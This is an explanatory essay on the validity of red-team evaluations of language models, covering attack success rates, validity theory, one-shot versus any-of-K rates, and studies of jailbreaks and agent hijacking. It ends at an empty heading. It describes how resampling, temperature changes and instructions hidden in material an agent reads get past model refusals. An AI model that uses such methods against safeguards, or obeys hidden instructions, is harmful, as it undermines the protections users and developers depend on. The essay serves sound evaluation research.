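# The validity of red-team evaluations of language models

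## Red-team tests and the idea of validity

A red-team evaluation is a test that attacks a language model with adversarial prompts to see whether it produces forbidden behaviour. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a user's message, called a prompt. Developers train most commercial models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and an adversarial prompt is worded to get around that training. Evaluators often report the result as a single percentage, the attack success rate, which is roughly the share of the attackers' goals that the model's replies met. Developers publish these rates in the documents that accompany a new model, and researchers use them to rank models.

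Validity concerns whether the percentage measures what readers think it measures. Psychologists and educational researchers have argued about validity since at least the 1950s, mostly in relation to school exams and personality questionnaires, and AI researchers have recently begun to use their ideas.

According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military used the term "red team" in the 1960s for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for the practice of thinking like an attacker.

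### From a prompt to a percentage

Suppose a publisher of detective novels puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it never to reveal who committed the murder. To test how well the chatbot follows this instruction, a tester picks 50 novels and writes one plain question about each, asking who the murderer is. These questions are seed prompts, which are forbidden requests before anyone applies an attack technique to them. The chatbot declines to answer any of them.

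The tester then rewrites each seed prompt with an attack technique, here role-play, and sends the 50 rewritten prompts to the chatbot (the target model). A judge reads each reply and decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) or a second language model. The scoring rule in this test is that an attack succeeds if the reply names a murderer. Each prompt and its scoring rule make up one item of the test. The judge counts 12 successes in 50 items, so the attack success rate is 24%.

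A competent programmer could automate this procedure in an afternoon, but it is harder to write an accurate statement of what the resulting number shows.

### Searching for failures and measuring vulnerability

If the publisher only wants to know whether the chatbot *can* leak an ending, one leaked ending is enough to show that it can. The testers don't need a representative sample of prompts, so they can choose the ones they expect to work. The main risk is that the judge has misread the reply. Finding no leak is weaker evidence that the chatbot can't leak an ending, since the testers may have run out of time or ideas.

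Whether a statement such as "this chatbot is more vulnerable than that one" is valid depends on which prompts the testers chose, how hard they tried and how the judge counted successful attacks. Feffer and colleagues found that organisations often leave the purpose of a red-team exercise vague. Their list of questions for planners distinguishes exercises meant to illustrate a few flaws from those meant to assess the risk of a particular flaw.

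Their case studies also show why it matters whether red-teaming is used to search for failures or to measure how often attacks succeed. In one exercise on an early version of Anthropic's Claude, crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful replies were easy to get there. In a search, this repetition is at worst wasteful, but a success rate computed from those attempts would partly reflect what was convenient for the testers. The large number of attacks collected, 38,961, would not correct this.

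The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on the measurement of AI systems, compares improvised red-teaming to examining a student with whatever questions come to mind. It proposes writing a test specification in advance that fixes the categories of attack, the minimum number of items in each, their intended difficulty and the scoring rules. The tester must still choose between breadth and depth. Fifty people working an hour each will cover many kinds of attack, but mostly with weak items. Five experts who each spend ten hours on a single kind will produce attacks strong enough to separate the most robust models, but will leave other kinds untested.

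There is a case against treating every red-team search as a measurement. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about known weaknesses. An organisation that expects to be graded has a reason to withhold them. So the objection that a red-team exercise lacks validity applies only to people who use it to estimate a quantity.

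### Four accounts of validity

Some tests are straightforward to validate in principle. An employer who uses a test to predict job performance can wait a year and compare the scores with the performance. But a psychologist who wants to measure proneness to anxiety cannot make such a comparison, because she cannot observe proneness to anxiety directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They called the thing to be measured a construct, a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

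In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures anxiety, since it might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. The psychologist therefore derives more predictions. If the test measures anxiety, students with high scores should also seem tense to their housemates, and the scores do correlate 0.45 with housemates' ratings of tenseness. If it measures ambition, the scores should correlate with vocational aims and social class, and they hardly do. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and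 the investigator has to decide which to revise.

The phrase "a valid test" is therefore imprecise. They wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same scores may support one inference but not another.

Cronbach and Meehl also discussed coaching, and their argument applies to language models. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves their schoolwork, the rise in the score is genuine, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of what the pupil can do. Training a model on published attack prompts is a form of coaching, so a lower attack success rate afterwards reflects a real improvement only if the model has also become harder to attack with prompts it was not trained on.

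Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) combined the separate kinds of validity into one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation and use of a score, and included the social consequences of testing in that judgement. His most practical legacy is his description of two threats to validity, which he thought were present in every assessment.

Construct under-representation occurs when a test is too narrow. Fifty role-play attacks in English leave out other techniques and languages, so a good result on them is weak evidence of resistance to attack in general. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct affects the scores. The standard example in red-teaming is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A chatbot that declines to discuss any novel would score a perfect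 0% on the publisher's test but be useless to readers. The Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter therefore recommends including harmless items, much as doctors check a diagnostic test on healthy people as well as sick ones.

Cronbach and Meehl had already shown how to roughly estimate such contamination. Suppose that, across many chatbots, the score for resisting attacks correlates 0.40 with the rate of refusing harmless questions. If resistance is defined as unrelated to over-refusal, then at least 0.40 squared, or 16%, of the reliable variation in the score is unrelated to resistance.

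What counts as irrelevant is not always obvious, and Messick called the matter "tricky and contentious". A chatbot with no information about a novel's ending cannot give it away. This lack of information distorts the score if the publisher wants to measure resistance to manipulation, but it belongs in the score if the publisher wants to know how likely readers are to learn the ending, because it protects the ending. The publisher has to say which it meant to measure, since that cannot be determined from the test results.

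That requirement is the centre of Kane's account. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, observed that the literature gave plenty of advice on how to collect evidence and much less on which evidence a given case called for. His answer was to let the proposed interpretation decide. In the fuller version, Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, the tester first lays out the claims that an interpretation and use of the scores involve, and then evaluates them. For the publisher the chain has four links:

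- scoring, from the chatbot's replies to a count of 12 successes;
- generalisation, from these 50 prompts on one day to all prompts of the same sort;
- extrapolation, from the tester's prompts to what actual readers will try;
- a decision, from the expected number of leaks to releasing the chatbot or holding it back.

Each link can break separately, and a strong one does not make up for a weak one.

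*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that this whole tradition had strayed from the subject of validity. It holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A related essay, *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh), separates three questions: what it means for a test to be valid, how anyone could know that it is, and when people ought to use its scores. It argues that theorists have given the last two far more attention than the first.

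The causal condition makes many familiar worries about AI precise. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, another chapter of the same textbook, diagrams the causes of a benchmark score (a score on a standard public test). Training should affect the score through the model's ability. If the training data contained the test items, there is a second path from training to score that bypasses ability, so the score can improve even if ability doesn't.

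### One score, two verdicts

In *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, Hathcoat (2013) describes the dispute as one about what validity is a property of. Kane holds that it belongs to the inferences and uses that people build on a score, while Borsboom holds that it belongs to the instrument. The dispute is more than verbal, because the two sides would judge some red-team scores differently.

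HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, scores language models on several safety tests. One of these tests, HarmBench, has 400 prompts, including direct harmful requests, harmful requests set inside a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a general tendency to refuse harmful requests could alone explain a model's HarmBench score. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer hidden abilities from patterns of passes and failures, and found that a single ability explained the results poorly.

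If they are right, the score fails Borsboom's condition as a measure of harmful refusal, whatever its purpose, because no single attribute of that kind produces it. For Kane, validity depends on what someone wants to claim from the score. The claim that one model refuses harmful requests more consistently than another fails on his view too, because it relies on the same missing attribute. But a company may still have a sound argument if it wants a rough first sorting of models, or if it cares only about copyright and looks only at those items. Stewart and colleagues, who start from Borsboom's condition, also allow that a composite score may be enough to rank overall safety for some purposes, and that narrower claims about particular behaviours can still hold.

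A test can also satisfy Borsboom's condition but be used in a way that Kane would not accept. The publisher's test satisfies the condition if resistance to attack is one real attribute and it alone produced the 24%. But if the publisher uses that figure, obtained in English, to approve a Japanese version of the chatbot, Kane would find a gap in the argument, because nothing supports the step from English to Japanese. Borsboom and colleagues could call this a bad use of a valid test.

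*Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) challenges the causal account by questioning whether an instrument can be valid regardless of its intended use. Kane's questions seem more useful to people who must decide whether to release a model. But Borsboom's condition is harder to avoid when a leaderboard describes one model as "more resistant" than another, since that phrase presupposes that resistance is a single property that one model has more of.

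### Kinds of evidence, and the limits of repetition

Whichever account they prefer, testers need evidence. The joint standards of the American professional associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, in their 2014 edition, sort it into five sources. Applied to a red-team test, they would be these:

- Test content: do the prompts cover the kinds of attack and harm that the score's name promises, and are the requests really forbidden ones?
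- Response processes: did the model refuse because it recognised the request or because the odd wording confused it, and did the judge apply the stated rule?
- Internal structure: do the items rise and fall together across models, as they should if they reflect one attribute?
- Relations to other variables: do the scores agree with other measures of resistance, and differ from measures of other things, such as over-refusal?
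- Consequences: does using the score bring the promised benefit, and do any harms that follow trace back to a fault in the test?

A tester does not need all five every time; the claim decides which of them matter.

The list has no separate heading for reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, though testers often cite it as if it settled whether a test is valid. Suppose the publisher's tester runs her 50 items ten times and gets between 11 and 13 successes on every run, or 22% to 26%, which is very stable. Then a colleague who has read the novels checks the 12 successes from the original run and finds that in nine of them the chatbot didn't know the ending and made one up, naming the wrong person. The judge's rule required only that the reply name a murderer, so the judge counted invented answers as leaks. The real leak rate is 3 in 50, or 6%, and rerunning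 the test with the same rule would not reveal the error.

The reverse also happens. Suppose the colleague replaces the judge and scores every reply correctly, but tests only five novels, drawn at random from a large catalogue in which the true rate is 6%. About 73 in 100 such tests will give a rate of 0%, and about 23 will give 20%. The average over many tests would be correct, but a single test gives a very poor estimate, and none can give 6% because five novels only allow results in steps of 20%.

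Cronbach and Meehl warned that high agreement among the items of a test may lower its validity, unless the theory of the construct predicts that agreement. For example, fifty rewordings of one request would give very similar results but cover only one of the many possible attacks. Agreement between repeats of one procedure is evidence of reliability, but agreement between procedures that have little in common is stronger evidence of validity.

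### Measurement theory comes to AI

AI researchers have drawn on political science as well as psychology. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wallach and colleagues (2025) adopted a scheme that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001 for concepts such as democracy. It begins with a background concept, the loose set of meanings that people attach to a word. The researcher turns this into an explicit definition, called the systematised concept, and then into indicators that can be counted. Wallach and colleagues criticised AI evaluations for combining the last two steps. In the publisher's case, the tester went directly from "keeping the ending secret" to prompts and a scoring rule. Writing a definition first would have forced her to decide whether an invented ending counts as a leak.

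Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim that somebody wants to make and ask how far it goes beyond what the test recorded. They do this because many evaluations already exist, and most people who use a score did not design the test behind it. If a model correctly answers problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the claim that it can also solve textbook linear algebra needs little further support. The claim that it reasons like a human expert needs far more. The support needed also depends heavily on whether the claim concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which cannot.

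This distinction is helpful for red-team scores. The claim "The chatbot leaked the endings of 6% of our novels under role-play attack" concerns a criterion, so its defenders mainly have to show that the prompts cover the catalogue and that the result holds outside the test. The claim "The chatbot resists manipulation" concerns a construct, and defending it requires something like the network of predictions that Cronbach and Meehl described. Salaudeen and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked out an explicit network of this kind for AI. This gap is serious because much already depends on benchmark results. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying a model as a systemic risk, which brings its developer heavier obligations.

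The logic of validation does not depend on the nature of the test-taker, so it applies to language models even though Cronbach and Meehl wrote of attributes "of people" and a model may have nothing that deserves to be called a trait. Messick said that scores may describe "objects or institutions", and gave the school dropout rate as an example. Cronbach and Meehl illustrated their argument with the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and later used to correct that sense. Anyone who infers a model's character from a count of its replies can fairly be asked to justify the inference.

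The objection does hold against applying human results wholesale to models. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that the structure psychologists find in human intelligence need not reappear in machines. The statistics also need care, because psychologists can test thousands of mostly unrelated people, while Stewart and colleagues had 81 models, 21 of them from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and models from the same developer are often closely related.

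Models make better subjects than people in another respect, because researchers can change them more freely. Cronbach and Meehl thought that retesting people after a deliberate intervention was more informative than retesting them after ordinary life events, but psychologists are limited in how they can intervene on a person. A researcher with access to a model can add or remove safety training, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. This is about as direct a test of Borsboom's causal condition as possible.

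## Conceptual analysis: what an attack success rate estimates

The publisher's chatbot had a 24% attack success rate under role-play attack. Suppose a rival publisher attacks its own chatbot and reports 40%. The difference may not mean that the rival's chatbot is easier to manipulate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often fail to support the conclusions researchers draw from them. A reader can sometimes find the fault without running an experiment, by working out what each percentage estimates.

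Their analogy is a clinical trial. Researchers give some patients a new treatment and others the standard one, and after three years 65% of the first group and 40% of the second are alive. These figures describe only the patients in the trial, so the researchers have to generalize to a wider population before they can say that the new treatment keeps more people alive in general. To call it "superior", they also have to judge that three-year survival matters more than, say, side effects or cost. The survival rate in the trial is an estimate of the rate in the wider population, which is called the estimand.

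Comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one is not a valid way to compare the treatments. Recruiting more patients would not help, because a larger sample only brings each estimate closer to its own estimand, and the two estimands differ. Chouldechova and colleagues found well-cited red-team studies that make this kind of comparison.

### From a goal to a measured rate

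Their framework builds on the scheme that Wallach and colleagues took from political science. It has four levels, which the publisher's test can illustrate:

- The background goal is what the tester cares about, here that the chatbot keeps endings secret.
- The threat model turns that goal into a definition with three parts. The success criterion, *s*, settles whether any given reply is a leak. The goal distribution, *D*, is the population of forbidden requests, such as one question about each novel in the catalogue. The conditions, *C*, state what attackers know, which techniques they may use and how many tries they get.
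- The protocol is the test as the tester runs it. Her 50 seed prompts stand in for *D*, her judge stands in for *s*, and her role-play procedure follows *C*.
- The measured rate is the result, 24%.

The threat model defines the estimand as the probability that an attack made under *C* achieves a goal drawn from *D*, where *s* determines what counts as success. The judge is not part of this definition, so when the publisher's judge mistook invented endings for leaks, the error made the measured rate inaccurate but did not change the estimand.

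The framework separates this sort of measurement error from a poor choice of definition. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". A program could apply this definition without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

Like Wallach and colleagues, Chouldechova and colleagues object that many studies don't define what they are measuring, so readers have to guess the threat model. This matters when a study ranks risks against each other. If a model gives in to 60% of prompts about adult content and 30% of prompts about crime, it may be weaker on adult content, or the study may have used easier prompts for that category. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving one class a novice test and another a graduate test. Comparing the two rates would make sense if both sets of prompts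 came from what users really ask, since the rates would then describe how often the model misbehaves on each subject in ordinary use. They still would not show that the model is inherently weaker on one subject.

### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing the exact values of the two estimands would bear on the claim. The second, measurement validity, requires each measured rate to be a valid measurement of its own estimand.

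A comparison can meet the first condition but fail the second. Two testers may agree on a threat model, but one may use seed prompts that ask for nothing forbidden. Or the judge may misread one model's replies more often than another's, so two equally safe models will get different scores.

Using an identical procedure does not guarantee either condition, and a fair comparison does not always require an identical procedure. To compare its English and Japanese chatbots, the publisher would need different prompts rather than the same English ones, and perhaps a different judge, all based on the same threat model. Shared benchmarks remove many accidental differences between studies, but a standard judge that makes more mistakes on one model will do so in every study that uses it.

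### One try or many

Chouldechova and colleagues' analysis of coherence mostly concerns the number of attempts, which is one part of the conditions. An attack success rate is normally the share of goals met, so a tester who makes several attempts at each goal has to decide when the goal counts as met.

The number of attempts matters because language models choose their words partly at random. The same prompt can get a refusal the first time and an answer the second. Let *p* be the probability that a single try at a particular seed prompt succeeds. The one-shot rate allows one response per seed prompt, and for *n* seed prompts it estimates the average of their probabilities:

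one-shot rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The any-of-K rate allows K responses per seed prompt and counts the prompt as a success if at least one response succeeds. If the tries are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the rate estimates:

any-of-K rate = 1 − [(1 − p₁)^K + (1 − p₂)^K + … + (1 − pₙ)^K] / n

Under the second formula, the probability of at least one success grows quickly with the number of tries, even when p is small. A seed prompt with p = 0.01 fails 99% of the time on a single try, but in 392 tries it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98.

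Converting between the one-shot success rate and the rate after several tries requires knowing how *p*, the probability that a single try succeeds, varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose two chatbots are tested on the endings of 50 novels. Chatbot A leaks each ending with probability 0.2 every time a reader asks. Chatbot B always leaks the same ten endings and never leaks the other 40. Both have a one-shot rate of 0.20, but after ten tries per novel, chatbot A will have leaked about 45 endings and chatbot B will have leaked ten.

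*The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the any-of-K rule with a third rule, which counts a prompt as a success only if all K tries succeed. This third rule measures how dependable an attack is.

| Rate | A novel counts as leaked if | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | the single reply leaks the ending | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Any-of-10 | at least one of ten replies leaks it | 0.89 | 0.20 |
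| All-of-10 | all ten replies leak it | 0.0000001 | 0.20 |

The two chatbots also need different repairs. The publisher could make chatbot B safe by removing ten novels from it, but chatbot A has no particular weak spot.

Researchers often call the any-of-K rate "Top-1", but they also use that name for other measures. Chouldechova and colleagues found one study in which it meant the success rate of the single best attack template across all prompts, and another in which it meant the share of prompts that at least one variant of the attack broke. These rates can differ widely. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one attack, bijection learning, in 36 settings against Mistral-7B, a small open model. The best setting broke 81% of the prompts and the average setting about 16%, but each prompt was broken by at least one setting, so the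 combined rate was 100%. All three figures are correct, and an author could report any of them as the attack's success rate.

### A published comparison of 0.89 with 0.31

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack called generation exploitation. The attack leaves the seed prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target model selects its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for an established attack called GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

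The two figures come from different numbers of tries. For generation exploitation, Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses per seed prompt, eight in each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response and the judge ruled on it, so 0.89 is close to the rate at which at least one of 392 responses succeeds. For GCG, they spent 500 steps refining an addition to each prompt and then generated one response with the final version, so 0.31 is the success rate for a single response.

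The arithmetic alone shows that 0.89 against 0.31 is no evidence for the new attack, but it cannot show which attack would do better on equal terms. To find out, someone would have to run a fairer test, such as the one Chouldechova and colleagues suggest, in which GCG would also get 392 tries, each with a different version from its 500 steps.

Mismatched rates can still be informative in one direction, which is consistent with Chouldechova and colleagues describing their conditions as sufficient. Suppose GCG's one-shot rate had been higher than the other attack's any-of-392 rate. Extra tries can only raise an any-of-K rate, so GCG would have been ahead at every number of tries from 1 to 392. In the published comparison, the attack with the higher rate was the one given 392 tries, so this argument does not apply.

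Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiments to find out what had produced the high figure. They drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 seed prompts in each of the 49 settings, and added two settings with a higher temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 in all but the highest-temperature settings, while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

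The example of the two chatbots shows how both can be true. At low temperature the model gives nearly the same reply each time, so most prompts either always work or never do, as with chatbot B. At high temperature the model behaves more like chatbot A. Many prompts that used to work became less likely to work, while many that had never worked gained a small chance. The average hardly changed, but over 49 tries the small chances added up. On the 13B model, most of the apparent vulnerability came from counting the best of many tries. The smaller 7B Chat model better fits Huang and colleagues' interpretation that certain settings make models more vulnerable, since its one-shot rate rose with temperature.

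Another re-run measured the baseline, the success rate of seed prompts with no attack applied. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attacks on eight models, allowing each attack about 50 tries per prompt but the plain prompts only one. They reported a baseline of 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain prompts 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0 and counted a prompt as successful if any of its 50 tries succeeded. The rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6. Repeating the plain prompts therefore seemed to work about as well as the best attack and better than most of the others.

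That result should be discounted somewhat. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that they used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, and they judged that many of the 160 prompts ask for nothing forbidden. A temperature of 2.0 is also extreme. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the exercise at 0.8, a common default. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. With one response per request, the success rate had been zero under all three of their judges. With 100, it was 100% under a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the reply was. An informal reading by hand put it at about 42%.

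Huang and colleagues built the classifier that gave 80%, and Chouldechova and colleagues used it to get 0.83. A stricter judge would probably have given a figure lower than 0.83. But even 42% is far above zero, so the main finding, that a baseline with one try is too weak a comparison for an attack with 50, still holds.

All these experiments used small or old models. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and several generations of more capable models have followed. The formulas hold for any model, so a new study that compares an any-of-392 rate with a one-shot rate makes the same mistake, but the measured figures may not carry over. If almost every forbidden request has a success probability of exactly zero on a current model, resampling will achieve very little. Only an experiment on that model can show whether this is the case.

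### How the rate grows with the number of tries

An any-of-K rate rises with K. Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly by attacking several commercial models with large numbers of randomly altered prompts. They found that the negative logarithm of the rate fell as a power law, in proportion to K^−b for some constant b. When the rate is high, its negative logarithm almost equals the share of original prompts for which every attempt has failed, so that share also falls roughly as a power law.

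Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this power law is odd. If each try at a single prompt succeeds with probability p, the probability that all K tries fail is (1 − p)^K, which shrinks exponentially, far faster than any power law. They checked 159 HarmBench prompts in the data from Hughes and colleagues and found that each one followed the exponential curve, while only the average across prompts followed the power law.

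The prompts that are hardest to break explain this. Suppose the success probabilities *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A prompt with *p* = 0.5 survives ten tries about once in a thousand. But the average survival rate over all prompts after *K* tries is 1/(*K* + 1), which is 9% after ten tries and 1% after a hundred. The easy prompts are broken almost at once, so nearly all the remaining prompts have a very small *p*, and some of them always have a much smaller *p* than the rest.

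Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild assumptions, only if it is. When b is smaller, more prompts have p near zero, and the share of survivors falls more slowly. Halving that share takes twice as many tries when b = 1 and about ten times as many when b = 0.3.

The theorem also explains why Llama 3 8B, another of Meta's models, was an exception, with repeated attempts succeeding faster than any power law would predict. Every prompt worked on it within the number of tries allowed, so it lacked the many very hard prompts that slow the average down.

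The number of successes on each prompt is therefore more useful to report than the average. With these counts, a tester can estimate the distribution of *p* and forecast the rate for a larger K. Feng, Liu and colleagues did this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), assuming that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From 100 tries per prompt, they forecast the any-of-1000 rate for twelve combinations of attack, target model and judge, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

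A simpler method, which takes each prompt's observed success frequency as its true probability, was off by 12 points. It fails because it treats a prompt that failed 100 times as one that will never work. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 tries.

The shape of the distribution is disputed. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran up to 10,000 tries per prompt on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and found that the exponent drifts upwards as tries accumulate. He argues that the probabilities are closer to log-normal, a shape with fewer extremely hard prompts than a power law requires. If he is right, forecasts with a fixed exponent will tend to be too low at large K. Consistent with this, nine of the twelve forecasts by Feng and colleagues fell below the observed rate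 and two fell above it, though several of the gaps were under one point.

Both accounts give much the same forecasts when extrapolated only ten times beyond the data. The dispute matters more for claims about a million tries, which few testers will ever check. Biroli also shows that "a try" is ambiguous, because drawing ten responses to one altered prompt has a different effect from drawing one response to each of ten altered prompts. Readers can't tell which was done from a report that gives only the total number of tries.

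### The persistent attacker

Real attackers don't stop after one refusal, which is a good reply to much of this criticism. They can automate thousands of requests and may need only one success. Feng and colleagues conclude that the any-of-K rate at a large K measures operational risk more faithfully than the one-shot rate. On that view, Huang and colleagues were right to count the best of 392 responses, and the one-shot figure was misleading.

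The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation takes a similar position on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), its staff hid malicious instructions in material an agent would read and recorded how often the agent obeyed. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. They wrote that multiple attempts may give more realistic estimates of risk in applications "where repeated attacks are possible".

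The CAISI figures also show why the distribution of success across attacks matters. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each independent try, almost all would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. Only 80% did, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time. Neither the one-shot average nor the any-of-25 rate would show this on its own.

The reply is right about which estimand suits a persistent attacker, but it doesn't justify comparing 0.89 with 0.31, because a persistent attacker could use GCG repeatedly too. It also leaves K unspecified. An attacker who runs an open model on a private computer can make as many tries as the hardware allows, while someone attacking a commercial service pays for each try and may lose the account after a few dozen. One try is realistic in other cases, such as an ordinary user who stumbles on a harmful answer or a fraudster whose first failed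 attempt would alert the victim. Each of these situations has its own conditions *C*, so anyone making a claim about risk has to specify which situation they mean.

The any-of-K rate also assumes that the attacker can tell which try succeeded. Suppose a reader asks the publisher's chatbot ten times who the murderer is and gets ten names, one of them correct. The any-of-10 rule counts this as a leak, but the reader still doesn't know who the murderer is. Huang and colleagues addressed this problem by having a scoring model choose one response for the judge to rule on. Chouldechova and colleagues found that letting the judge choose instead raised the rate only modestly. This small increase offers limited reassurance because Huang and colleagues had trained the scoring model in the same way as the judge, so the two would tend to make the same mistakes.

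More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a model refuses every request and the judge mistakes one refusal in a hundred for a success, at random. The one-shot rate will be 1%, close to the true rate of zero, but the any-of-100 rate will be 63%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including the choice among responses, since a judge that is accurate enough for single replies may be useless for the best of a hundred.

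A very large K tends to erase the differences a comparison is meant to reveal. In Feng and colleagues' tests, nine of the twelve any-of-1000 rates were above 88%, and one was 100%. They also show how to estimate the number of tries an attacker needs to break a given share of the prompts. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, breaking 95% of the prompts took 484 tries per prompt, and their method had predicted 466. A number of tries is easier to interpret than a rate close to 100%, since a defender can consider it alongside the cost of a request or a limit on requests per user.

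Rankings can also change with K. Feng and colleagues found that random text changes did worse than a trained attack called ADV-LLM on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger reversal on Vicuna, an older open model. An attack called rewriting beat DeepInception by 64% to 32% when rewriting was allowed up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception was allowed one. When they allowed both at most five, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. They had also cut the number of separate searches that rewriting could run, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

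Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success as a curve against the number of tries, with plain prompts on the same chart as a baseline. Readers can then see the risk from a casual user, who makes few tries, and from a persistent attacker, who makes many. The curve takes little extra work, because a tester who has made 100 independent tries per prompt and recorded each verdict can calculate the any-of-K rate for every K from 1 to 100. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define the rate ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code. Without detailed records, nobody can work out afterwards what rate a different rule would have given.

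## Audits of test content: do the items cover what they claim?

A threat model defines the requests and attacks that a red-team score is meant to cover, but the score is informative about them only if the test items represent them. Content validity is the degree to which the items represent the whole domain the test claims to cover and include nothing outside it. A test can fall short by being too narrow, like the publisher's 50 role-play prompts, or by including prompts that ask for nothing forbidden.

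An auditor can check much of a test's content without running a model, by reading the prompts and comparing them with what the test claims to cover.

### Writing a specification

Exam designers usually begin by defining the domain. They then write a specification that sets how many items each part of the domain should get, and ask experts to rate each draft item. Finally, they check the items they keep against the specification.

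Suppose the publisher decides that its chatbot must not name a murderer, reproduce pages of a novel or reveal a customer's details. It worries about attacks from readers who use role-play, write in another language or work towards a request gradually over several messages. The test can include at most 120 items. The publisher cares most about protecting endings, so it gives them half the items and splits the rest equally between the other two hazards. It expects role-play and gradual conversation each to be twice as common as switching language, so it gives each of them 40% of the items and language-switching 20%.

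The number of items in each cell is the product of its two shares and the total of 120. For murderers under role-play, this is 0.5 × 0.4 × 120 = 24. The figures in brackets show how each cell divides into easy, medium and hard items.

| Forbidden result | Role-play | Another language | Gradual conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a murderer | 24 (8, 8, 8) | 12 (4, 4, 4) | 24 (8, 8, 8) | 60 |
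| Reproduces pages of a novel | 12 (4, 4, 4) | 6 (2, 2, 2) | 12 (4, 4, 4) | 30 |
| Reveals a customer's details | 12 (4, 4, 4) | 6 (2, 2, 2) | 12 (4, 4, 4) | 30 |
| Total | 48 | 24 | 48 | 120 |

A hard item here is an attack that few chatbots resist. The tester can't reliably judge difficulty by reading the draft items, so she would first try them on several other chatbots. The industry consortium MLCommons has a taxonomy of attacks that could supply more columns in the table of test content. A test whose items are chosen as it runs would need a rule to preserve the proportions of each kind of item.

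The original 50 items all belong in the top left cell, so the 24% success rate gives no direct information about the other eight.

The grid also shows the weights. If attacks succeed on 24% of the murderer items, 4% of the copying items and 2% of the customer items, the overall rate is 13.5% with the publisher's weights but 10% with equal weights. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the failure rate in each category by how often real users make such requests. That weighting suits a claim about how often users will receive harmful replies. It would give almost no weight to a rare but serious failure, such as leaking a customer's address, unless the publisher also weighted by severity.

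### Asking experts about each item

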